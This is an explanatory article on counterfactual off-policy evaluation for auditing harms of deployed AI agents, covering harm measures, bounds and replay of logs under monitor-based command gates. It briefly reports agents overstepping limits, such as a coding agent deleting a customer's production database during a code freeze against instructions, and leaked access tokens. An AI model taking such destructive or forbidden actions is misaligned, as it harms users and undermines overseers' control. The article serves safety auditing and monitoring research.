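# Counterfactual off-policy evaluation for auditing the harms of deployed AI agents

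## What an audit from logs is asked to show

Counterfactual off-policy evaluation is a family of methods for estimating how a decision-making system would have performed under different rules, using only records of what it did under the rules it had. The methods come from statistics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards, and have been tested mainly in medicine. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a payment, and then acts on the results.

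*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that proposes commands and a second model, the monitor, that scores each command for risk. The log covers 7,200 runs in which the system executed every command whatever its score, and in about a third of those runs the agent broke the written safety policy. A proposed gate would refuse any command that scored above a threshold, and the agent would have to try something else. The audit has to estimate whether the gated agent would have done less harm, and how much less. The researchers used a sandbox (an isolated test computer), so they could later run the agent with such gates and check the forecast. A company with a live agent has the log but can't check its forecast this way.

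Sometimes the right approach is to switch the gate on and count the harms, but a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed, and a separate test campaign costs money and may not resemble real use. The harms can also be hard to undo. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior, and its examples include deleted remote code branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to a shared computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a production database. Getting a decent sample could mean causing a few hundred more such incidents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also cites the expense of running every new candidate agent in the real environment. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) makes the same point about self-driving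 software, where each update could need road tests across many kinds of traffic and terrain.

Some events can't be rerun. In July 2025, during a code freeze, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a customer, after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 253 incidents collected from public reports. Running a more careful agent today can show how often such an agent deletes databases, but not whether SaaStr's database would have survived that day.

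### The terms

An *episode* is one recorded run of an agent from start to end, covering what the agent saw, what it did and what followed. Many papers call this a "trajectory". In the coding case, an episode records the task, the proposed commands, the monitor's scores, the computer's output and whether the agent broke the safety policy.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses each action from what it has seen. A language model is a policy because it maps a prompt and its context to a response. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models from logged data, starts from this observation. In the coding case, the policy must include both the model and the gate, because together they determine which command runs. The *logging policy*, which older papers call the behavior policy, is the one that was running when the log was made, here the agent with no refusals.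 The *target policy* is the alternative whose harm the auditor wants to know, here the agent with the gate.

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the results of the target policy from episodes that the logging policy produced. Write $\tau$ for an episode, $h(\tau)$ for a score that is 1 if the episode contains harm and 0 if not, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ produces that episode. The harm rate of a policy is then

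$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,h(\tau).$$

The auditor holds a sample of episodes drawn from $p_{\text{logging}}$ and wants $J(\text{target})$.

Whether that is possible depends first on *coverage*, the condition that every situation and action the target policy would reach also has a chance of appearing in the log. The refusing gate fails this condition because the agent would read a refusal and act on it, but the logging policy never refused anything, so none of the 7,200 episodes shows what the agent does next. It might find a safe route, or it might cause the same damage with a command that the monitor scores lower. Ten times as many episodes of the same kind would not help. A gate that ended the run at the first risky command would be much easier to evaluate, because the agent does nothing after the stop. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for regions that the target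 policy visits often and the log covers poorly. Such regions can still meet the coverage condition, but an action with a one-in-a-million chance is unlikely to appear in a log of ordinary size.

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded cause that influenced both the action taken and the outcome. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can approve each risky action by hand or use "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of those under manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the modes were not assigned at random, and developers may tend to approve by hand when they are about to touch a production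 system. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally safe, and an auditor could correct for this confounder only if the log recorded what was at stake in each session. The gap may well reflect a real difference in safety, but the two percentages alone are not enough to show that it does. They also aren't harm rates for ordinary use, because they describe only flagged sessions.

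Collecting more varied data through exploration can improve coverage, but it does not remove confounding (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

The last term is the *structural causal model*, a model in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of a random noise term. For the coding agent, one line of such a model reads

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the computer at step $t$, $a_t$ is the command and $u_t$ is the noise, meaning everything else that mattered: a server that timed out, another program writing to the same file. Once $u_t$ has a value, nothing on that line is left to chance. The policy is another function in the same model. To ask about the target policy, the auditor takes out the logging policy's function, puts in the target policy's, and leaves the rest alone.

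### Three kinds of question

The question "How harmful is this agent compared with that one?" can mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An auditor can establish what happened by counting harms in the logs. About a third of the logged coding runs ended in a violation. The count needs a careful definition of harm but no theory of causes.

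An audit may be asked to estimate what would happen on average under the target policy. This is a forecast about a population of episodes, and logged data can support it under three conditions. The log must cover the target policy. It must record whatever influenced both the actions and the outcomes. The rest of the world, including the tools, the users and the model behind the agent, must also behave as it did when the log was made. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. If the conditions hold, the responses follow the same distribution under both policies, so their probabilities cancel when the episode's probability under the target policy is divided by its probability under the logging policy. This leaves the *importance weight*, which is the probability of the logged actions under the target policy divided by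 their probability under the logging policy. Averaging the harm scores with these weights gives an estimate of $J(\text{target})$ without a model of the environment. When the conditions fail, the data may still confine the answer to a range.

An audit may be asked what would have happened in a particular episode under the target policy. Even a perfect experiment cannot fully answer this. Suppose 1,000 runs look alike in everything the log records, the logging policy caused harm in 300 of them, and a large randomized trial has established that the target policy would have caused harm in 200. Those 200 might all be among the 300, in which case the target policy would have prevented harm in 100 runs and caused no new harm. Or they might all be among the 700 runs that went well, in which case it would have prevented harm in all 300 and caused harm in 200 others. A trial of the two policies would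 show harm rates of 30% and 20% in both cases. But the chance that the target policy would have prevented the harm in a given harmful run is one in three in the first case and 100% in the second.

The two cases differ in whether the same circumstances, or noise, make a run go wrong under both policies. A *noise model* is an assumption about how this noise links the outcomes under the two policies. The simplest is monotonicity, which in this example means that the policy with the lower harm rate never causes harm in a run that would have gone well under the other policy. Only the first case satisfies this assumption. Monotonicity is often plausible, but no data from either policy can test it.

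Courts often have to decide whether an action caused a particular injury. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* states that in civil cases a defendant counts as the cause if the injury would more likely than not have been absent but for the defendant's action. "More likely than not" means a probability above one half. Here that probability can be as low as one third or as high as one, depending on the noise assumed, so two experts who agree on every measured harm rate could reach opposite verdicts on the same episode.

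The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers (seeing, doing and imagining, from lowest to highest), and the three questions here match them closely. A model that can answer questions about single past cases can also forecast averages, but forecasts of averages do not settle single cases, since nobody can rerun a drug trial on the patients who received the drug and withhold it this time. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves, roughly, that data from one layer are almost never enough to answer the questions of a higher one. Answering those questions requires added assumptions about the mechanism, and the conclusion is only as good as those assumptions.

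Many papers on off-policy evaluation use "counterfactual" for estimates of a target policy's average outcome, because that policy never ran. Rawat separates this use from the stricter one, which concerns what a different action would have done in a particular realized episode. A "counterfactual harm estimate" could be either, so readers need to know which it is before relying on it.

### Two lines of work

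Methods for estimating averages came first. They build on survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to correct an uneven sample by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be included. Precup and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2000, weighting episodes instead of survey respondents. Statisticians studying treatments that unfold over time had meanwhile been working on much the same problem, and *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) covers methods from both literatures. Methods for single cases go back to Pearl's structural models and were combined with the methods for averages fairly recently. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) modeled an agent and its partly hidden environment as one structural causal model. They inferred the noise in each logged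 episode, then replayed the episode under a different policy with that noise held fixed. They wanted better estimates of averages, and they proved that averaging these replays over the log gives the correct average if the model is right. They tested the method on a box-pushing puzzle whose moves had no randomness, so the only noise to infer was the starting layout. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) focused on single episodes. Oberst and Sontag wanted to identify the patients for whom a proposed treatment policy would most likely have changed the outcome, so that doctors could review those patients' charts. Because the outcomes were random, they faced the same ambiguity as in the 1,000 runs, and they proposed a particular noise model, the Gumbel-max model, to resolve it.

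Most of the evidence on how off-policy evaluation performs comes from healthcare, where the alternatives are worst. Letting an untested program learn on real patients is unacceptable. Trials have to be large, and *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* points out that even then they often reveal little about which treatment suits a given individual. Hospitals already hold long records of decisions and outcomes, with the physicians' own habits as the logging policy. Those records have problems that an agent auditor should expect too. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* warns that patients whose treatment happened to match the program's advice may just have received better care in general. Weighting can also leave little usable data. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of sedative dosing, 2,531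 admissions carried about as much information after weighting as three would have.

Agents are easier to audit than patients in one respect, because part of their randomness can be logged. When Zhao and colleagues reran the same model on recorded inputs with the recorded random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws), it reproduced all 99 episodes they tried. The seeds capture only the model's own randomness. The state of other people's servers at the time, like a patient's unrecorded symptoms, can't be recovered, and on some systems the model's output also changes with how the provider groups requests together.

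### The order of the work

An auditor first writes down which events count as harm, what the target policy is, and what harm rate would be too high. The auditor does this before anyone looks at results, because a company that chooses its definitions afterwards can choose the ones that favor approval. The auditor then replays the recorded inputs through the target policy's rule to find the first step in each episode where it would have acted differently. Up to that step, the log already shows what the target policy would have done. For the remaining steps, the auditor estimates an average harm rate where coverage allows, then widens the estimate to allow for causes the log may have missed.

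The auditor estimates effects in single episodes after the averages, because these estimates need a noise model as well as a sound account of the environment. The auditor should repeat them under other noise models that fit the same data, then look for tests that the result would fail if it were wrong. Finally, the auditor decides whether to approve the change, refuse it or collect the missing evidence. In the coding case, the log alone supported no verdict on either of the two gates under study, so the researchers had to collect more evidence by saving the state of the sandbox before each risky command and rerunning the blocked episodes from there.

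## Choosing which harm to measure

If an agent's logging policy caused harm in 10% of episodes and a sound estimate puts the target policy at 8%, the company can truthfully announce that the change reduces harm by a fifth. But the same rates are possible if the target policy causes harm in 8% of episodes, all of which would have gone well under the logging policy. The rates also don't determine whether a person harmed under the logging policy had a 20% or a 100% chance of avoiding harm under the target policy. Before estimating anything, an auditor has to decide whether the audit should measure the overall change in harm, the new harm the change causes, or the chance that it would have spared someone who was harmed.

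### Four measures

Let $Y_L$ be 1 if an episode ends in harm under the logging policy and 0 if not, and let $Y_T$ be the outcome that the same episode would have under the target policy. The *average difference* is

$$J(\text{target})-J(\text{logging})=P(Y_T=1)-P(Y_L=1),$$

which is minus 2 points here. The *subgroup difference* is the same quantity among episodes that share a recorded feature $x$, such as the type of task:

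$$\Delta(x)=P(Y_T=1\mid X=x)-P(Y_L=1\mid X=x).$$

The feature has to be settled before the two policies diverge, since otherwise the policies themselves would change which episodes belong to the group.

Both differences depend only on how often harm occurs under each policy. The *share newly harmed* depends on how the two outcomes pair up within an episode:

$$N=P(Y_L=0,\;Y_T=1).$$

Its counterpart is the share spared, $S=P(Y_L=1,\,Y_T=0)$. Episodes that end in harm under both policies add equally to both harm rates, so $S-N$ equals the fall in the average rate. In the example, $S$ is 2 points larger than $N$, whatever the value of $N$.

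The last measure concerns an episode that has already ended in harm. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the other policy would have spared it:

$$PN=P(Y_T=0\mid Y_L=1)=\frac{S}{P(Y_L=1)}.$$

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) illustrates the probability of necessity with a smoker who has cancer. In this example, it is the probability that the smoker would not have had cancer if they had never smoked. The share newly harmed and the probability of necessity both measure *counterfactual harm*, which is harm that occurs under one policy in an episode where it would not have occurred under the other.

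### What rates of 10% and 8% leave open

In 1,000 episodes, the logging policy harms 100 and the target policy would harm 80. If all 80 are among the 100, the change harms nobody new and spares 20. If none of them are, it harms 80 new episodes and spares all 100. Every overlap in between fits the two rates equally well. Writing $p$ for the harm rate under the logging policy and $q$ for the rate under the target policy, the *bounds* (the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the stated assumptions) are

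$$\max\{0,\,q-p\}\le N\le\min\{q,\,1-p\},$$

$$\max\Big\{0,\,\frac{p-q}{p}\Big\}\le PN\le\min\Big\{1,\,\frac{1-q}{p}\Big\}.$$

More data of the same kind will not narrow them, because they already treat $p$ and $q$ as exactly known.

The share of episodes newly harmed, $N$, and the share newly spared, $S$, can be calculated by assuming how each episode's outcomes under the two policies are paired. Monotonicity, the assumption that the target policy makes no episode worse, sets $N$ to zero. Independence, the assumption that an episode's outcome under one policy carries no information about its outcome under the other, gives $N=0.90\times0.08=7.2\%$ and $S=0.10\times0.92=9.2\%$. Independence is right if the log records every lasting cause of harm and the rest is luck, drawn afresh each time. That is partly true of agents that choose their commands by random sampling. But if a company replaced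 a policy that harms 10% of episodes with an exact copy of itself, independence would imply that the change newly harms 9% of episodes. An auditor who assumes independence when reporting a share newly harmed should also report this 9%, the figure that luck alone would produce.

Watson and Beckers also propose a weaker form of monotonicity for mechanisms that involve real chance. Here, it means that the target policy never raises the *probability* of harm, given all the hidden causes, though an unlucky draw can still turn a good episode into a bad one. This weaker assumption rules out very little when harm is rare.

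| Assumption | Newly harmed | Spared | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 8% | 2 to 10% | 20 to 100% |
| Monotonicity | 0 | 2% | 20% |
| Weaker monotonicity | 0 to 7.3% | 2 to 9.3% | 20 to 93% |
| Independence | 7.2% | 9.2% | 92% |

Under the formula for the probability of necessity, the upper bound is 100% unless the harm rates of the two policies add up to more than 100%. For any rare harm, then, average harm rates cannot rule out that the target policy would have spared every victim. The lower bound exceeds one half only when the target policy cuts the harm rate by more than half.

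### Narrowing the range with recorded features

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, treats the share newly harmed as a problem for anyone who tests a product change on users. If half the users click on a page whether they see version A or version B, the new version may have affected nobody, or it may have won over one half of the users and lost the other. Kallus proves that data determine the share only in degenerate cases, where within every group of look-alike users either the two policies act the same or one of them has a certain outcome. Otherwise the best available answer is a range, which recorded features can tighten:

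$$E[\max\{0,\,q(X)-p(X)\}]\le N\le E[\min\{q(X),\,1-p(X)\}].$$

Here $p(X)$ and $q(X)$ are the harm rates among episodes with features $X$, and the formula assumes that those features account for any confounding.

Suppose one coding episode in ten touches a production system, and a gate on risky commands cuts the harm rate in those episodes from 73% to 44%. In the other 90%, the gate's refusals lead the agent to try clumsy workarounds, which raises the rate from 3% to 4%. The overall rates are still 10% without the gate and 8% with it. But the share newly harmed now lies between 0.9% and 6.3%, instead of between 0 and 8%, and the probability of necessity for a randomly chosen harmed episode lies between 29% and 83%.

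These figures also refute monotonicity, because a gate that never made an episode worse could not raise the rate in any group. The 1,000 look-alike runs described earlier had no recorded differences to check, so their data could not contradict the assumption. When the log does record differences, the data can contradict monotonicity but can't confirm it.

The subgroup differences also suggest a better policy, which is to use the gate only on production systems. This would lower the overall harm rate to 7.1% and newly harm at most 2.7% of episodes. An auditor could find that policy without estimating counterfactual harm. The upper bound fell in this example only because harm on production systems was so common that the two rates there added up to more than 100%, and few real logs will contain information that predicts harm that well.

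### Should safety decisions count counterfactual harm?

At least when harm is yes-or-no, anyone who weighs new and spared harms equally will reach the same decision from either kind of measure, because $S-N$ equals the fall in the average. The dispute is about whether a new harm should weigh more than a spared one.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that a measure of harm should account for what would have happened otherwise. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so comparing outcome rates cannot distinguish them. But 10% of all patients would die under the second treatment and live without it, while the first treatment kills nobody. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors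 prefer the first treatment because they care who or what caused a death. They propose splitting the expected gain from an action into benefit minus harm, relative to some default action, and giving the harm extra weight.

In a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, lowering the dose slightly from the one with the greatest average effect cut counterfactual harm by 90% and reduced the average effect by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumption about how one patient's responses to different doses are linked, which could not be tested with the trial data.

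Unlike a penalty on counterfactual harm, an ordinary risk penalty can deter an agent from beneficial actions. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages a client's investment under a penalty for variable returns. The assistant would cancel the investment rather than make a trade that adds a certain $10, because the penalty treats market swings as though the assistant had caused them. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actual outcomes will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. The proof relies on their counterfactual definition of harm, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that definition.

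Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also tie harm to causation, but argue that comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened is too crude. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, but most people would say that the drone harmed them. To handle such cases, their definition tests for causation by varying the action while holding some of the actual facts fixed (here, that the rebels never attacked). An event is harmful if it caused, in this sense, an outcome worse than a stated default. All four measures above miss this kind of harm. For example, the probability of necessity is zero if an agent deletes a database minutes before a faulty script would have done so.

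The most familiar example of assessing individual harms is the legal "but for" test in civil cases, which concerns one particular injury rather than a rate.

#### The objections

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference does not need counterfactuals, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) he called the counterfactual approach to choosing treatments "utterly meaningless". In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) apply the argument to medicine. They argue that a patient has a predetermined outcome for each treatment only if the universe is fully deterministic. Even then, nobody has the information to predict both outcomes, so decisions must rest on probabilities. In their example, 49% of treated patients recover, compared with 21% of untreated patients. Treating every such patient gives a 49% recovery rate, and no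 other rule that uses the same information can do better. A rule that leaves some of them untreated to avoid counterfactual harm therefore leads to fewer recoveries, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, are more neutral about the philosophy but make the same practical point. They contrast counterfactual harm with interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment that has a worse expected outcome than the alternative for people with the same known features. This is another form of the subgroup difference. They think interventionist harm is closer to medical practice, where a doctor who picks either of two equally good treatments has met the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They warn that, in general, "more people will die"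 if policymakers minimize counterfactual harm when the outcome is death.

In the running example, suppose that 1.5% of episodes are newly harmed and 3.5% are spared, and that the auditor counts each new harm three times. The change scores 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, so the auditor rejects it. As a result, 20 more episodes in every 1,000 end in harm than if the auditor had approved it.

Supporters argue that this drawback is sometimes worth accepting. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives the example of a judge choosing between release and cash bail. Suppose bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases but causes a rearrest in 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose it, even though it lowers the overall rearrest rate.

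They chose those numbers to answer *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024), which had used the same ones to make the rule look absurd. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability one in six and a gun that kills with probability one in seven. If the two outcomes are independent and being killed by the switch counts twice as much as being saved by it, then under the rule, the player should keep the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil think a preference for the status quo may make sense when switching sacrifices particular people to save others, as with two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions. The guns differ from the antidotes because switching guns doesn't sacrifice anyone in particular.

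If an agent's gate only changes which runs go wrong by chance, there is little reason to give the newly harmed runs extra weight. But if it shifts harm onto users with an unusual file system, those users have a real complaint. An auditor who knows each user's file system can detect this shift from the subgroup difference, without any assumption about pairing.

The remaining objections concern consistency and measurement. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example in which pairwise comparisons of three options for tuberculosis form a cycle. Strong antibiotics leave at least half the patients better off than no treatment does, weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones do, but leaving patients untreated is better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. The cycle arises because small and large differences count equally. Koch and colleagues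 concede that pairwise comparisons can produce cycles, but prove that counterfactual preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over all possible outcomes together. An auditor comparing several candidate policies can avoid cycles by scoring each policy against the same baseline.

Dawid's worry about determinism also has a partial answer. Watson and Beckers prove that models with irreducible chance allow exactly the same combinations of outcomes as deterministic ones, so the range of 0 to 8% holds on either view. They add that a decision may need only the upper bound: if even the largest possible share newly harmed is tolerable, the exact share doesn't matter. But neither answer makes the share newly harmed observable, which remains a drawback for an audit. After deployment, a company can compare a forecast harm rate with the actual one, but it can never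 check an estimate of the share newly harmed in this way.

The two sides disagree less about detecting harm than about weighing it. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl describe a hypothetical drug that cuts deaths among men by 28 points in a randomized trial. Combining the trial with records of men who chose for themselves shows that 21% of all men would die with the drug and live without it. Mueller and Pearl took this as proof that counterfactual analysis is indispensable. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the men's own choices are a recorded feature like any other. The drug cuts deaths by 70 points among men who would choose it and raises them by 70 points among men who would decline it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, when trial and observational data can properly be combined,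 the counterfactual lower bound on harm is above zero exactly when the average effect is harmful in some such group. An auditor who checks the right subgroups will therefore detect any harm that a counterfactual analysis could establish. The theorem does not cover harm that the data allow but do not establish, such as the 8% in the running example.

### Matching the measure to the task

The decision to approve a change should rest mainly on the average difference in harm, along with subgroup differences for the users and systems the change might hurt. Both are forecasts that can be tested against later outcomes. If the change might move harm from one set of people to another, the report should also give the share newly harmed, as a range. A company that wants to count new harms more heavily should set the weight before seeing the results, since the weight can reverse the decision.

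Someone reviewing an incident wants to know whether a particular safeguard would have prevented it, which is a question about the probability of necessity. If the harm rate is 10% without the safeguard and 8% with it, these averages alone only place that probability between 20% and 100%. People often quote the 20% reduction in harm as the chance that the safeguard would have helped, but this assumes monotonicity. Details of the episode may narrow the range, so a reviewer should look for them before making an assumption about noise, especially when outcomes have several levels of severity and yes-or-no monotonicity is no longer enough to determine the answer.

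Judging liability also requires the probability of necessity, but the legal standard determines how much the auditor must know. Sarvet and Stensrud discuss a reading of American malpractice law under which a doctor is liable only if the injury was certain with the treatment and certain not to occur without it. Harm rates alone could establish this if they were 100% with the treatment and 0% without it. Under the "more likely than not" standard of civil cases, average harm rates are enough only if the alternative policy would have cut the rate by more than half for cases like this one. A cut from 10% to 8% is far too small. In that case, an expert who testifies to a single figure for the probability of necessity is relying on an assumption that the court should hear about.

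The parties must also agree on which alternative to compare the outcome with. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies after an AI system misses an operable tumor. The family compares the outcome with what a human reader would have found, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate overall. In a case about a coding agent, the alternative might be a more cautious agent, a human engineer, or no change to the database. The probability of necessity for the same episode can differ depending on the alternative.

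## Replaying the log up to the first changed action

Once an auditor has chosen a measure of harm, the easiest evidence to get about a stricter approval rule is already in the log. Such a rule, like the gate in the coding case, can allow a proposed command, end the episode, or refuse the command and let the agent try something else. To *replay* the log, the auditor applies the new rule to each episode's recorded inputs until the *first deviation*, the first step where the new rule gives a different decision from the old one. Replaying even thousands of episodes takes very little compute because no agent runs and no command executes.

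Suppose an episode has four commands and the new rule would have refused the third. The first two commands would still have run, with the same results. The rest of the log records what happened when the third command ran.

### Agreeing, stopped and continuing episodes

Zhao and colleagues sort replayed episodes into three groups. In an *agreeing* episode, the new rule would have allowed every command. In a *stopped* episode, it would have ended the run. In a *continuing* episode, it would have refused a command, and the agent would have carried on along a path that the log never shows. Writing $P_L$ for probabilities under the logging policy and $P_T$ for probabilities under the target policy, the harm rate is

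$$J(\text{target})=P_L(\text{agree, harm})+P_L(\text{stop, harm before the stop})+P_T(\text{continue, harm}).$$

For agreeing episodes, the auditor counts the logged harms. For stopped episodes, the company has to declare what follows the stop, because the old rule never ended a run and the log has no record of what happens when one ends. Zhao and colleagues count a stop as a failed task, keep any harm done before it, and assume that no harm follows.

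The assumption that a stopped run causes no later harm can matter a lot. In one log of 1,000 coding episodes, replay estimated a harm rate of 3.9% under a stopping rule that would have ended 372 episodes before any harm occurred. If a stopped run later led to harm with probability $p$, say because it left a migration half finished, the rate would be $0.039+0.372p$, which reaches 10% when $p$ is about 16%. When the researchers switched the rule on for another 1,000 runs, 3.0% caused harm, close to the forecast. But they again assumed that stops caused no later harm, so the agreement doesn't test the assumption.

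The researchers repeated the comparison with an airline booking agent, where harm meant a booking change that broke the airline's written policy. The harm rate was 46.3% in replay and 46.2% in live runs. They had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 3 points, which is a loose standard for a rule that lowered harm by only 5 points.

Episodes that continue after a refusal are the hardest to evaluate because the log has no data on what would have followed. Importance weights cannot fix this, so the auditor can only consider the best and worst cases for what the agent would have done next.

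### What has to stay the same

Replay is valid under two conditions. The first is that nothing changes except the rule. Forecasts of averages also require this. A provider breaks this condition if it updates a model without announcing it or changing the model's name.

The jobs in a replayed log can also differ from those a new policy would receive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a replayed log keeps the old policy's selection of cases. It lacks the jobs the old policy turned away, and it may look easy because the old policy sent the hard jobs elsewhere. A live policy can also change which jobs arrive next. Developers who are repeatedly refused might start doing their riskiest work by hand, and the agent's harm rate would then fall even if total harm did not.

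The other condition is that the agent does not anticipate the change. An agent whose prompt mentions a new approval rule may choose different commands from the first step, before the rule has refused anything. The logged steps would then not show what the agent does under the new rule, even in episodes where the old and new rules seem to agree. The auditor cannot confirm either condition from logs made under the old rule, and also needs the company's release records and information about what the agent can read about its own oversight.

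Replay is also limited to assessing rules stricter than the one used to make the log, because a looser rule would run commands whose results the log doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise companies to log under the most permissive rule that is safe. That rule will depend on the system, and for an agent with access to production data it may be fairly strict.

### Rerunning the episodes that the log leaves open

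The main experiment used the log of 7,200 coding episodes. Zhao and colleagues considered two rules that refuse a command and let the agent try again. The lenient rule would have refused at least one command in 14% of episodes, and the strict rule in 41%. They said in advance that they would approve a rule only if they could show, with 95% confidence for each figure, that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%.

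The logged actions agreed with the strict rule throughout 4,271 episodes, 387 of which contained harm. In another 92, the refusal came at the last permitted step, so nothing could follow it, and 23 of these already contained harm. In the remaining 2,837, the agent would have continued after the refusal. If all of these ended in harm, the total would be 387 + 23 + 2,837 = 3,247 episodes, or 45.1%. If the agent did nothing harmful after a refusal, only harm from before the refusal would count, and the rate would be 10.0%. Reading the log more carefully could not narrow this range, which includes the 25% limit.

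To narrow it, the researchers reran the blocked episodes from sandbox states they had saved during logging, without reference to either rule. Each rerun began with a refusal, and the agent then continued under the new rule. They fixed their predictions before looking at 14,400 live runs, 7,200 under each rule.

| Way of estimating harm | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
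| Ignore the rule | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Treat each refusal as the end of the run | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Delete refused commands and keep the rest of the log | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Rerun from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Based on the reruns, the researchers approved the strict rule and declined the lenient one, and the live runs led to the same decisions. If they had treated each refusal as the end of the run and taken the results at face value, they would have approved the lenient rule, because this shortcut ignores everything the agent does on its next attempt. They would also have rejected the strict rule, because the shortcut counts every refused run as a failed task. The other shortcut, deleting the refused commands, happens to lead to the right decisions here, but its estimates are off from the live rates by more than 2 points.

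The reruns slightly underestimate harm. In all four comparisons of this type that Zhao and colleagues made, including one with the airline agent, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than the reruns predicted. For both rules in the table, the 90% interval for the gap excludes zero. One possible reason is that the restored sandbox differed slightly from the original. The researchers checked that its files matched, but not everything else that might affect a run. They prove that such errors can shift the overall harm rate by at most the error in the restored runs multiplied by the share of continuing episodes. With 41% of episodes continuing, an error of 5 points in the reruns could shift the overall rate by about 2 points, so an auditor should want a larger margin than that before approving a rule on reruns alone.

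Once the log existed, the reruns needed 15% as many agent calls as running both rules live on every task. Including the calls used to make the log, the figure is about two-thirds. The saved states took up 441 gigabytes, though the researchers later calculated that 173 would have been enough to estimate harm.

Longer episodes make the log less useful for evaluating rules that let the agent continue. In a separate log of 600 episodes with up to 40 steps, the share of episodes that still matched such a rule fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40, and the range of possible harm rates widened to between 4.3% and 47.3%. Episode length did not cause this problem for a rule that ends the run.

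All of this evidence comes from a narrow setting. The agents were open-weight models from one family, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and they were not trying to evade oversight. They worked on sandboxed coding tasks and simulated airline bookings, and harm was labeled by a fixed program. A real company's agent also acts on outside servers and other people's files, which no snapshot can restore. The logic of replay still applies there, but the reruns may be less accurate.

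### Replacing the model

A new model can act differently from the old one at every step, so it tends to diverge from the log almost immediately. Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 episodes, and it reproduced none of them. From this result, an auditor can conclude that the new model would likely reproduce at most about 4% of episodes, but can't conclude anything about harm.

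Exact agreement is a strict requirement. The original model reproduced all 99 episodes under the original settings, but only two when the server used different numerical routines and only one when it used a different numerical precision. A rephrased message counts as a deviation even if the command is equivalent, because the agent reads its own earlier text at the next step. So for a new model, the auditor has to run fresh episodes from the start or use statistical methods that don't require exact matches.

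Even the original behavior is hard to reproduce on hosted models, because their output can vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often replayed actions match the logged ones, rather than assuming they do. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

### Distinctions that a log can lose

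If the new rule had ended the earlier four-command episode at the third command, it would have prevented harm done by the fourth command but not harm done by the second. When the log keeps only one harm flag per episode, the auditor can't tell which command did the harm and has to assume that the stop would have come too late.

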